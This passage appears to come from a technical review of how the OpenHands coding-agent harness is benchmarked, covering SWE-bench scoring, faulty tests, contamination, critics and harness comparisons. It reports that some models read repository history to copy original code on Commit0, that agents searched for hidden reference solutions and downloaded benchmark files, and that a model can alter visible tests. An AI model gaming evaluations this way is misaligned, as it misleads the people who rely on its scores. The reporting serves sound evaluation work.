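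But the agent has to estimate p from its own tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied eight open models and found that hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent had passed a test of its own. Under the formula, a p of 70% justifies another round. Stopping at the first passing test would therefore be too early for these models, although it would save many of the extra steps that Cim and colleagues counted.

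Open-ended tasks reward every improvement, and AutoLab and FrontierSWE keep an agent's best submission, so a bad step can't lower its score. If time is free, the agent should use all of it. If time has a price, Zheng and colleagues show that the decision depends on the expected gain from the next step:

```
chance of a new best score × expected size of the improvement  >  cost of the step
```

One rule is to stop a run once its score stops improving, as people often do when training machine-learning models. Zheng and colleagues found that a long stretch without improvement makes a new best score less likely, clearly so on FrontierSWE, but doesn't make the next improvement smaller. The size of that improvement depends on *headroom*, the distance between the run's best score and what other runs achieve on the same task.

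Two runs of the model GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task illustrate the difference. When they had used 35% of the budget, neither had improved for about the last tenth of it. One had 65 points and later gained another 22.7, while the other had 91 points and gained 1.0. A rule based only on the time since the last improvement would have treated them the same.

In the replays, a rule that estimated headroom from other models' scores beat the best tuned alternatives by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE, while using half the budget on average. A version of the rule that used stagnation instead achieved less than half that gain. Evaluators who run several models on the same tasks have the scores required to estimate headroom, but someone with a new problem usually doesn't.

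Working longer can lower an agent's final score unless the harness keeps the best result. In the replays, returning the last submission instead of the best one lowered the score by about 8 points. AIDE had to choose its best solution without seeing the real score. It sometimes chose a weaker one, and its medal count occasionally fell as a run went on.

OpenHands gives the model the same finish action on pass/fail tasks and on tasks where a working solution can still be improved. This suits SWE-bench reasonably well, since more work can't raise the score of a correct patch. On MLE-bench, or on the optimisation contests of ALE-Bench, where OpenHands could also exit voluntarily, the action lets a model submit its first adequate solution and leave most of its time unused.

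## How an OpenHands run is scored, and what it has scored

The *adapter*, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, gives the agent its task and collects the edited files when the run ends. On SWE-bench, a separate program then tests whether the edits fix the bug.

### One task from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, includes a form field called SelectDateWidget for choosing a date. One task in SWE-bench Verified, django-16667, is a report that this field crashes when a request contains an extremely large year, month or day. An OpenHands evaluation handles it like this:

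1. The adapter starts a container from a saved image with the right version of Django and its dependencies. It also sets an iteration limit and a time-out.
2. A setup function prepares the container, for example by adding files or setting environment variables.
3. The adapter puts the bug report into an instruction for the agent. The hidden tests stay out of both the instruction and the container.
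4. The agent works unattended, with automatic replies to any messages, until it finishes or reaches a limit.
5. Another function runs in the same container and extracts the patch.
6. The adapter saves the patch along with the instruction, the settings, the full history, usage metrics such as cost, and the last error.
7. SWE-bench's evaluation program sets up a fresh container with the original code, applies the patch and runs the hidden tests.
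8. The task counts as resolved if the tests for this bug now pass and the older tests still do.

The steps up to the saved record follow OpenHands's *Evaluation Harness* guide for V0. V1's benchmark repository has separate scripts for each benchmark and, according to OpenHands's instructions, specifies the exact commit of the SDK to install. Reporting the repository's version therefore also identifies the harness.

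Step 7 uses a fresh container, so only the patch carries over. A fix that depends on a newer library the agent installed in its own sandbox will fail here. A model can also fail by renaming a method and updating the visible tests to match, because the project's own tests will still call the old name. Epoch AI therefore tells models in its prompt not to modify the tests, according to its SWE-bench Verified page.

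For each task, SWE-bench's program saves the applied patch, the tests' full output, and, if something went wrong, a log of why it stopped. To score a changed patch, a user has to give the run a new name, or the program may not evaluate it.

Tasks don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. OpenHands' *Evaluation of LLMs as Coding Agents on SWE-Bench (at 30x Speed!)* reports that running 32 sandboxes at once in the cloud cut a SWE-bench Lite evaluation from several days to several hours.

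### When a fault counts as a failed task

Several faults can make a task fail even though the model did nothing wrong:

| Fault | What the scoring program receives |
|---|---|
| The container doesn't start | No patch |
| The model's provider refuses calls, for example because of a rate limit | No patch, or an unfinished one |
| The sandbox crashes partway through | Whatever the adapter can recover, possibly nothing |
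| The test environment has an incompatible library or no network | A correct patch that fails its tests |

The resolve rate doesn't distinguish tasks that ended in an error from tasks with a wrong fix. The *SWEbench User Guide* for AISBench, another tool that uses the official scoring program, defines accuracy as resolved tasks divided by all tasks, including those that ended in an error.

OpenHands saves the last error with each result, so a researcher can find the affected runs and repeat them. Repeating a run is fair if a server failed. But an agent can also crash its own sandbox by using up the memory, and repeating that run gives it a second attempt that other agents didn't get.

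Some evaluators instead leave out tasks that don't run reliably. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It reports that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although later Anthropic releases used all 500. A model that resolves 360 of 477 tasks scores 75.5%. In the worst case, where it would have failed all 23 excluded tasks, its score on the full 500 would be 72.0%. When Epoch removed its 16 excluded tasks from GPT-5 Mini's results on the official leaderboard, the score changed by only 0.1 points.

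### The 2024 results

On SWE-bench Lite, one of its 15 benchmarks, the original OpenHands paper compared CodeActAgent with scores that other projects had published:

| Harness | Model | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 27.3% |
| Moatless Tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% |
| Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | 26.3% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 22.0% |
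| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 (January 2024 release) | 19.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 (November 2023 release) | 18.0% |

OpenHands's best score, 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 1.3 points below Agentless's 27.3% with GPT-4o, so the two results differ in both model and harness. If Claude is better at programming, Agentless might have scored well above 27.3% with it, and the gap between the harnesses would be larger. The results with GPT-4o in both harnesses suggest this, because the gap there is wider. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both, OpenHands solved only two fewer tasks than Moatless Tools.

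The 8-point lead over SWE-agent could be due to the model, the harness or both, because SWE-agent ran an older model and the table has no row for SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The paper also uses other benchmarks to argue that CodeActAgent is a generalist. The agent scored 15.3% on WebArena, where it delegated the browsing, and 52.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the other comparisons are fairer than those on SWE-bench Lite. On 68 machine-learning tasks from ML-Bench, CodeActAgent solved 76.5% and Aider 64.4%, both with GPT-4o. On HumanEvalFix, where the task is to repair a single function, CodeActAgent fixed 79.3% of bugs without an example, while SWE-agent fixed 87.7% after seeing a full solution to one of the test problems.

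The phrase "one general agent" needs some qualification because the scores came from different agents and versions. The SWE-bench and WebArena scores came from version 1.8 of CodeActAgent, while most of the others came from version 1.5. The 32.1% on GAIA, a test of research questions, came from GPTSwarm, a different agent in the framework.

### Fourteen models in one harness

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched models in the April 2026 version of their SDK paper. They ran 14 models in OpenHands, seven closed and seven with downloadable weights, on five kinds of work. The table gives the two best scores for each, along with the best published score from any system:

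| Work | Benchmark | Best in OpenHands | Second in OpenHands | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported issues | SWE-bench Verified | 76.6% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 75.6% (GPT-5.4) | 79.2% |
| Writing a library from scratch | Commit0 | 56.2% (GPT-5.4) | 56.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 12.5% |
| Frontend work | SWE-bench Multimodal | 44.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 41.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | None |
| Writing tests that reproduce a bug | SWT-Bench | 78.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 78.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 84.0% |
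| Gathering information | GAIA | 80.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 78.8% (GPT-5.4) | 74.6% |

Wang and colleagues count these results as the state of the art on three of the five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multimodal, where the test set they used had no earlier published score. Each figure is the highest of up to 14 scores, and no single model came first on every benchmark, so using one model for all five would give lower scores on at least some of them.

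Several of the leads are very small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 was one percentage point, or five of the 500 tasks, behind Claude Opus 4.5, though Wang and colleagues write that Claude models "dominate issue resolution and testing".

The paper also reports inconsistent results on Commit0. Its text gives GPT-5.4 a score of 62.5% and a 12.5-point lead over the next model, while its table gives 56.2% and shows a tie. OpenHands's instructions for Commit0 use a set of 16 tasks, so the two scores differ by one task, ten versus nine. With so few tasks, the standard error of one score is about 12 points, and even the lead in the text would be only two tasks.

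### The OpenHands Index

The SDK paper's results come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that OpenHands (2026) launched on 29 January with nine models and continues to update. All models run in the Software Agent SDK. The team chose five kinds of work based on what people used OpenHands Cloud for, then picked an existing benchmark for each. The Index reports accuracy, cost and running time, and the overall score is the average of the five benchmark scores.

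A snapshot from 2 June 2026 has these models at the top:

| Model | Average score | SDK version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9 | 1.18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.2 | 1.11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7 | 1.11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 1.18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.3 | 1.13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.6 | 1.8.3 |

The models ran in different versions of OpenHands. Opus 4.8 scored 3.7 points higher than Opus 4.7 but used a newer SDK, so some of the gain could come from the software. The move from V0 to V1 raised one model's score by 8.2 points and left another's unchanged, though the version may usually make little difference.

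Averaging also gives a lot of weight to each task in the smallest benchmark, Commit0. One Commit0 task adds 6.25 points to that benchmark's score and 1.25 points to the average. One SWE-bench Verified task adds 0.04 points to the average, so it takes about 31 of them to equal one Commit0 task. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.8 points, which is less than one Commit0 task adds to the average.

The scores for each kind of work are more informative than the average. Michelini and Neubig reviewed them in *The OpenHands Index* three months after the launch, when Opus 4.7 was the newest Claude model. Claude clearly led in writing tests, GPT came first in gathering information, and both were well ahead on Commit0. Opus 4.7 stood out in frontend work. Many models did well on SWE-bench Verified, and Michelini and Neubig name no leader there. DeepSeek-V3.2, the cheapest model they discuss, cost about a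 tenth as much as Claude.

OpenHands publishes the complete trajectories behind the Index, and these have exposed a serious flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which the agent must rewrite a real library after most of its code has been removed. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the containers still had the repository's full history, so an agent could find and copy the original code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University discovered this with Hodoscope, a tool that groups similar actions from many trajectories. It showed an unusual cluster of commands for reading the history, which only certain models had used.

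OpenHands removed the history and ran the models again:

| Model | Before | After | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

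MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight solved tasks and took almost four times as long, as one would expect if it had been copying. The other four models each lost two tasks, and Neubig suggests they had used the history too, though less. A drop of two tasks could easily be chance for any one model, but all four are less likely to have dropped by chance. DeepSeek finished faster without the history, which is hard to explain if it had been saving time by copying.

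The old scores may also explain the contradiction in the SDK paper. Before the fix, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 62.5%, exactly 12.5 points more than MiniMax-M2.5. The sentence about GPT-5.4 could be left over from an earlier draft about GPT-5.2-Codex, although this is only a guess.

### Several attempts and a critic

All the scores so far allow one submission per task. A model's replies vary, so a second attempt can produce a different patch. If a model fixes a bug in half its attempts, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct patch. Choosing that patch without seeing the hidden tests is difficult.

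*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes how OpenHands trained a critic model to choose between several attempts at the same task. The agent attempted each SWE-bench Verified task several times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at a setting that made the model's replies vary. OpenHands discarded patches that broke existing behaviour or failed a test that reproduced the bug, then submitted the remaining patch whose trajectory the critic scored highest.

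The critic was a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B that learned from trajectories on SWE-Gym, a separate set of tasks. The final step of each training run received a value of 1 if the patch passed its tests and 0 if it failed. Each earlier step received 99% of the value of the next:

```
r(t) = 0.99 × r(t + 1)
```

An action 50 steps before a successful ending therefore has a value of about 0.61, and every action in a failed run has a value of 0. The critic learned to predict these values from the trajectory.

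| Attempts per task | Resolved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 303 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 332 |

Five attempts solved 29 more tasks than one, at roughly five times the cost plus the cost of the critic. Wang found that the score rose by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled, which works out to 2.5 points per doubling. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from discarding patches that failed tests.

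A results table should list these two scores in separate columns. Otherwise, a rival harness that resolved 63% with one attempt would rank below OpenHands's 66.4%, even though it beat OpenHands's single-attempt score of 60.6%. The share of tasks for which at least one attempt was correct also needs its own column. That figure is higher still, but no real user could achieve it because it relies on the hidden tests to identify the right patch.

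OpenHands released a new critic in March 2026, after finding that critics trained only on benchmark data didn't work well on real users' sessions. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) measured this with AUC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Those critics got 0.45 to 0.48 on real sessions, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A critic trained on real sessions, using whether the agent's code survived as the sign of success, got 0.69, which means it still ranked about three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

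Given eight attempts at a task, the new critic picked a correct patch 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Both figures cover only the SWE-bench Verified tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, so they are not scores for the whole benchmark. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks were like that, the 15.9-point gain would add about 4.8 points to the overall score. Much of the benefit may be available with far fewer attempts. Accepting the first attempt that the critic scored above a threshold beat random choice by 17.7 points and needed 1.35 attempts on average.

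### How far SWE-bench Verified can still separate models

Top models have little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified. In an April 2026 Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, called it saturated at 93.9%, which leaves about 30 tasks unsolved. Models below that level can also be hard to tell apart. When Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked at SWE-bench's own leaderboard for models in a common harness in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of the newer Opus 4.6 by about one point, or five tasks.

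Faulty tests are another problem, as with the Django date field. To satisfy the bug report, the field only has to stop crashing. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the hidden test also requires it to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the report. A programmer could reasonably stop the crash by returning the date as the user submitted it, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but this solution would fail the task.

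OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular fix, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. These percentages apply to unusually hard tasks, but even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

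Aggarwal and Hu looked for the same fault in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fixes. On tasks already known to be faulty or sound, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The 30 best submissions to the leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

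When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. This would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because looser tests pass more patches, both correct and incorrect. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

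Other tests are too weak to catch wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write stricter tests, partly by creating subtly wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. They retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 submissions, and 19.8% failed. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

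These two corrections move scores in opposite directions, and both depend on what counts as correct. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. They reject 25 patches that don't convert the password to text first, because those patches fail if the password is a number. One could argue that this test demands something the issue didn't ask for, which is the fault Aggarwal and Hu were looking for.

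Faulty tests distort comparisons less than scores, because a fault that affects every submission equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The top four submissions each lost 12.0 to 16.6 points under the stricter tests, and the top 30 gained 6.6 to 12 points under the looser ones. Faulty tests could therefore shift the gap between two leading submissions by roughly 5 points, on top of any shift due to chance. That could erase a 2-point gap between two models in the same harness, but not a 20-point one.

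Contamination is harder to measure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of Django. The 93.9% score raises the same suspicion, because a model with about 30 failures must have passed at least 50 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged faulty. It may have memorized the required details or guessed them from each project's conventions.

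A model that was trained on more of the fixes can therefore outscore a model that is better at programming, and correcting the tests will not reveal this. The risk is lower when researchers compare two harnesses running the same model, because the model has memorized the same fixes in both cases. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* lists the contamination risk as high for SWE-bench Verified and medium for the OpenHands Index, which includes SWE-bench Verified.

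OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed less contamination. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of those tasks for overly strict tests, a higher share than in SWE-bench Verified. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

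## How researchers use OpenHands as a baseline

OpenHands appears in research papers in three roles, and a score supports a different claim in each.

| Role of OpenHands | What stays the same | What changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | OpenHands and its budget | The model | Which model does best in OpenHands |
| General-purpose rival | The model and budget, ideally | OpenHands or a specialised agent | Whether the specialist beats an agent that anyone can already use |
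| One of several harnesses | The models and budget | The harness | Which harness gets more out of those models |

### One harness for several models

Teams that build a new benchmark usually want to test models on it without also building an agent. TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a set of office tasks in a simulated software company, was an early example. The researchers ran different models in OpenHands, which already had the shell, browser and file editor the tasks required. Four of them, including Neubig, had also co-written the OpenHands paper.

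In 2026, Kumar and colleagues ran four models in OpenHands on their benchmark of molecular simulations. They ran the same models in Claude Code and Codex, so their results show what testing in OpenHands alone would have missed.

The benchmark has 200 problems. In one, the agent has to find the average potential energy per particle in a block of polyethylene. It writes the input files for a simulation program, runs the simulation and reports the number. An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value or within the simulation's statistical error, whichever is larger. Some problems ask for several quantities, and all of them must be correct. Five researchers in the field repeated 50 of the simulations and matched all 95 reference values, so the problems seem to be sound.

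Each agent had five minutes plus three times as long as the reference simulation took, which came to just under an hour for the polyethylene problem. Every combination of model and harness ran once:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 30.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.5% | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

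Opus 4.8 leads GPT 5.5 by 12.5 points in OpenHands but by only 2 in Claude Code, while GPT 5.5's lead over DeepSeek grows from 5.5 points to 20. A researcher who had used only OpenHands would have concluded that Opus was clearly the best of the four models and that DeepSeek was close to GPT 5.5, whereas one who had used only Claude Code would have concluded that Opus and GPT 5.5 were close and DeepSeek was far behind both.

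Kumar and colleagues also compared the models by partial credit, the average share of quantities each model got right. On this measure, Opus had a small but significant lead over GPT 5.5 overall, and all of it came from the OpenHands runs. The two models did not differ significantly in either of the other harnesses. GPT 5.5 may work less well with OpenHands' tools or prompts, but these scores can't show which part of the harness is responsible.

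Using one harness for every model is still better than comparing scores from unrelated set-ups. Models separated by large gaps kept their order, with Qwen last and DeepSeek third in all three harnesses. But a claim based on OpenHands alone should be limited to how the models compare in OpenHands, particularly if the gap is no larger than the 12.5 points here.

### A general-purpose rival for a specialised agent

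Researchers who build a specialised agent have to show that it does something a general one can't. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ALE-Bench* on 40 optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site. A typical problem is to choose delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them. Nobody knows the best possible answer to these problems, so a program can always improve. The benchmark converts an entry's rank against the human contestants into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500. Human contestants average 1,260.

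The specialist, ALE-Agent, builds a tree of programs. It picks a promising program, asks the model for 30 new versions at once, tests them on 50 sample cases and repeats from the best candidates. Its prompts also include advice on techniques that often work in these contests, such as simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck.

OpenHands ran as version 0.34.0 with its default agent. Both agents had up to four hours per problem, and each configuration ran once. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a subset of ten problems, along with a simple loop that keeps showing the model its test results and asking for a better program:

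| Harness | Performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 903 | $3.25 |
| Simple refinement loop | 1,198 | $11.10 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| ALE-Agent with expert advice | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| ALE-Agent with advice and tree search | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The full ALE-Agent would have placed in the top 7% of human contestants by average performance, and OpenHands in the bottom fifth. The intermediate rows show several causes for the 976-point gap. The basic ALE-Agent, without the advice or tree search, already beat OpenHands by 264 points. Adding the advice and extra rounds of refinement gained 97 more. The tree search gained the other 615 but multiplied the cost by nine.

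The simple loop has no specialist knowledge either, yet it beat OpenHands by 295 points, probably in large part because OpenHands stopped early. Dividing the cost per problem by the cost per reply suggests that the model replied about 24 times per problem in OpenHands, 70 times in the loop and nearly 900 times in the full ALE-Agent. OpenHands also got through all 40 problems in less than a day, working on four at a time, whereas runs of four hours each would have taken about 40 hours in total.

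The prompts may have encouraged the exits. The first prompt included instructions to request an evaluation instead of exiting, and to keep improving a solution even after it passed the tests. But the message returned with each evaluation included a sentence inviting the agent to finish if it thought it had done its best. The simple loop had no such option. Without that sentence, OpenHands might have scored much closer to the loop, but only a new run could confirm this.

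Within the four-hour limit, one ALE-Agent run also cost about as much as 30 OpenHands runs. A researcher could have spent the same amount running OpenHands repeatedly on the same problem and submitted the program that scored best on the sample cases. This would be a stricter test of whether the tree search itself helps or whether any method of producing hundreds of programs would work as well.

Two smaller studies from 2025 used OpenHands in a similar way, with a limit of 50 steps per task. *TimeSeriesGym* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with AIDE, the specialist from MLE-bench, on machine-learning tasks that involve data recorded over time. Both ran GPT-4.1 on six tasks, with three attempts per task and up to four hours per attempt. AIDE made valid submissions in 66.7% of attempts and OpenHands (again version 0.34.0) in 44.4%. The study also counted "reasonable" submissions, which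 for Kaggle tasks meant those that beat the median on the public leaderboard. AIDE produced these in 27.8% of attempts and OpenHands in 11.1%.

Cai and colleagues concluded that AIDE was the better harness, which agrees with MLE-bench. However, they tested each harness on only six tasks, with three attempts per task, for a total of 18 attempts. AIDE made 12 valid submissions and OpenHands made 8. AIDE made 5 reasonable submissions and OpenHands made 2. If the attempts were independent, the difference in valid submissions would be about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it.

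Padigela, Shah and Juyal (2025), in *ML-Dev-Bench*, used 30 everyday machine-learning jobs, such as loading a dataset, fixing a training script or implementing part of a model. They ran OpenHands 0.21.1, a simple loop of their own called ReAct, and AIDE:

| Harness | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 of 30 |
| ReAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 30 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 of 30 |
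| ReAct | GPT-4o | 5 of 30 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 5 of 30 |

Agents that used the same model scored about the same in this table. With Claude, OpenHands finished one task ahead of ReAct, and with GPT-4o, ReAct tied with AIDE. OpenHands, the general agent, leads AIDE, the specialist, by three to one, but OpenHands ran with Claude and AIDE only with GPT-4o. ReAct went from 5 tasks with GPT-4o to 14 with Claude, so AIDE might also have done far better with Claude.

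AIDE was also at a disadvantage because it is built for tasks that end in a score it can improve, and many of these tasks have no such score. The result is valid evidence of where AIDE is useful, but it doesn't contradict AIDE's lead on Kaggle competitions.

### Several harnesses side by side

When researchers compare harnesses, OpenHands is one of the harnesses tested, and the models serve to make the comparison fair. Kumar and colleagues also analysed their simulation results this way and found that the choice of model explained 16.4% of the variation in scores, while the choice of harness explained only 0.14%.

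The second figure is so low partly because the harness's effects on different models cancel out. Compared with Claude Code, OpenHands raised DeepSeek's success rate by 8.5 points and Opus's by 4.5 but lowered GPT 5.5's by 6. The pairing of model and harness explained a further 0.98%, seven times as much as the harness alone.

The first figure depends on which models the researchers chose. Qwen solved at most 5% of the problems in any harness, and including such a weak model makes the choice of model look very important. For Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Their partial-credit scores, averaged over the three harnesses, differ by 0.05 out of 1, while changing the harness moved each model's score by about 0.12.

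Kumar and colleagues repeated some runs on 50 of the problems, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points. Those repeats all used Claude Code, so they don't directly show how stable the OpenHands results are.

Models don't necessarily score highest in their own developer's harness. In a separate test with eight models on 50 harder problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.2 Codex both scored highest in OpenHands, while GPT 5.5 scored highest in Claude Code. None of these leads was larger than two problems.

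Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, repeated every run, which makes their comparison easier to interpret. They slowed down seven applications, each made up of many small programs that communicate over a network, by adding common design faults. In a banking application, for example, they split up a program so that each transfer needed four extra network calls. The agent had to find and remove the fault. Its score was the percentage of the added delay it removed, or zero if it broke something or took a forbidden shortcut such as turning off security checks.

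The study covered 65 tasks, with a limit of two hours for each and 20 minutes for any single command. The researchers ran OpenHands 1.11.0, OpenCode 1.18.3 and Claude Code 2.1.114 with the same three models, through the same provider and with the same instructions. Three repetitions made 1,755 runs. The averages were:

| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 38.3 |
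| Qwen3.7-Max | 39.2 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.8 | 29.4 | 23.4 |
| Average | 37.0 | 33.8 | 33.7 |

OpenHands had the highest average, 3.2 points above OpenCode and 3.3 above Claude Code, but neither lead was statistically significant. The reported p-value for the lead over OpenCode implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +7.5 points, so the true difference could be zero or about twice the measured one. Zhang and colleagues write that these results don't prove the harnesses equivalent. The models differed more clearly, with GLM 12.7 points ahead of DeepSeek.

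A single run could easily have misled Zhang and colleagues. Across three repetitions with GLM, OpenHands scored 46.0, 44.1 and 36.0, while OpenCode scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3. The first run alone would have suggested a near tie, the second a lead of more than 9 points for OpenHands, and the third a lead of about 3 points for OpenCode.

None of the models came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. This choice let all three harnesses use the same models, but it makes Claude Code's score of 33.7 weak evidence of how well it performs with Claude.

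Adding one tool to a harness made more difference than switching harnesses usually did. Nearly half of the runs that scored zero produced working code that did not reduce the delay, usually because the agent misjudged which part of the system was slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Claude Code with Qwen a tool that measures where the system spends its time. Its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any of the nine original combinations. They ran this version only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the design is a good way to test a specialised component because it keeps the model and the rest of the harness the same.

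### Equal limits in the finite-element study

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) compared OpenHands with a much simpler harness in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. They gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate, for example, how a plate bends under a load. Six models each attempted every task five times in each harness, for 510 runs per harness.

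The simple harness, SimpleAgent, offered only two actions, running Python code and submitting an answer. It rejected a submission unless the agent had run some code and the latest run had ended without an error. OpenHands had a terminal, a file editor, a browser, planning tools and subagents, and its agent could finish at any time. Both were limited to two million tokens, 200 iterations and two hours.

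OpenHands hit the token or time limit in 83 runs and SimpleAgent in 9. Combining these with the study's counts of incorrect submissions gives the following picture:

| | OpenHands | SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission | 322 | 355 |
| Incorrect submission | 103 | 146 |
| Reached a token or time limit | 83 | 9 |
| Ended without a submission | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate, all runs | 63% | 70% |
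| Success rate, submitted answers only | 76% | 71% |

SimpleAgent solved more tasks overall, but a higher share of OpenHands' submissions were correct. Selection may explain part of this difference, because the runs that hit a limit were probably on harder tasks, and excluding them raises the share of correct submissions. Still, the difference suggests that OpenHands fell behind more because it ran out of budget than because it wrote worse code.

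The token limit may have stopped runs long before they reached the iteration limit. If resent history counts toward the token limit and each step adds 1,000 tokens, history alone would use up two million tokens in a little over 60 steps. OpenHands' default condenser first shortens the history at about the same point, which would be too late to help. The largest loss on a single task fits this explanation. Kimi K3 solved that task in all five attempts when it wrote the code in a single reply without a harness, but in OpenHands all five runs reached the token limit without submitting anything.

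Running out of budget doesn't explain every failure. GPT-5.6 Luna also solved one task in all five single-reply attempts but in none of its five OpenHands runs, and it submitted an answer every time.

Equal token limits can therefore favour a harness that uses fewer tokens. A limit of two million tokens is fair for comparing how much each harness achieves with that many, but it is too low for OpenHands if researchers want to know which harness produces better code when it has enough tokens.

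The two harnesses also differed in their access to files and the internet. In preliminary runs, OpenHands agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their working folder, so Hamdi and colleagues moved the harness into a container that hid those files. OpenHands still had internet access, while SimpleAgent had none. OpenHands agents used the browser in 30 runs, and some downloaded material from the benchmark's public repository, which contained tasks from an earlier version. If this affected the scores, it probably helped OpenHands, so it can't explain why OpenHands came second. A general agent with a shell therefore needs stricter isolation than a harness that can only run short Python programs.

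### What makes a baseline too weak

People who build a specialised agent may spend months improving it but only an afternoon installing OpenHands, which can unintentionally bias the comparison in favour of their own work. A baseline can be too weak because of its budget, model, prompt or version, or because its score came from someone else's experiment.

The same step limit can allow one agent to do much more work than another. TimeSeriesGym gives each agent 50 steps, but one step in AIDE produces a complete solution, while one step in OpenHands can be a single look at a file. Cai and colleagues describe a run in which OpenHands spent several steps reading one source file 60 lines at a time, looking for an import instruction that was in the project's README. They reasonably treat this as poor planning and report a similar pattern in AIDE, but in OpenHands, reading that one file used a tenth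 of the step budget.

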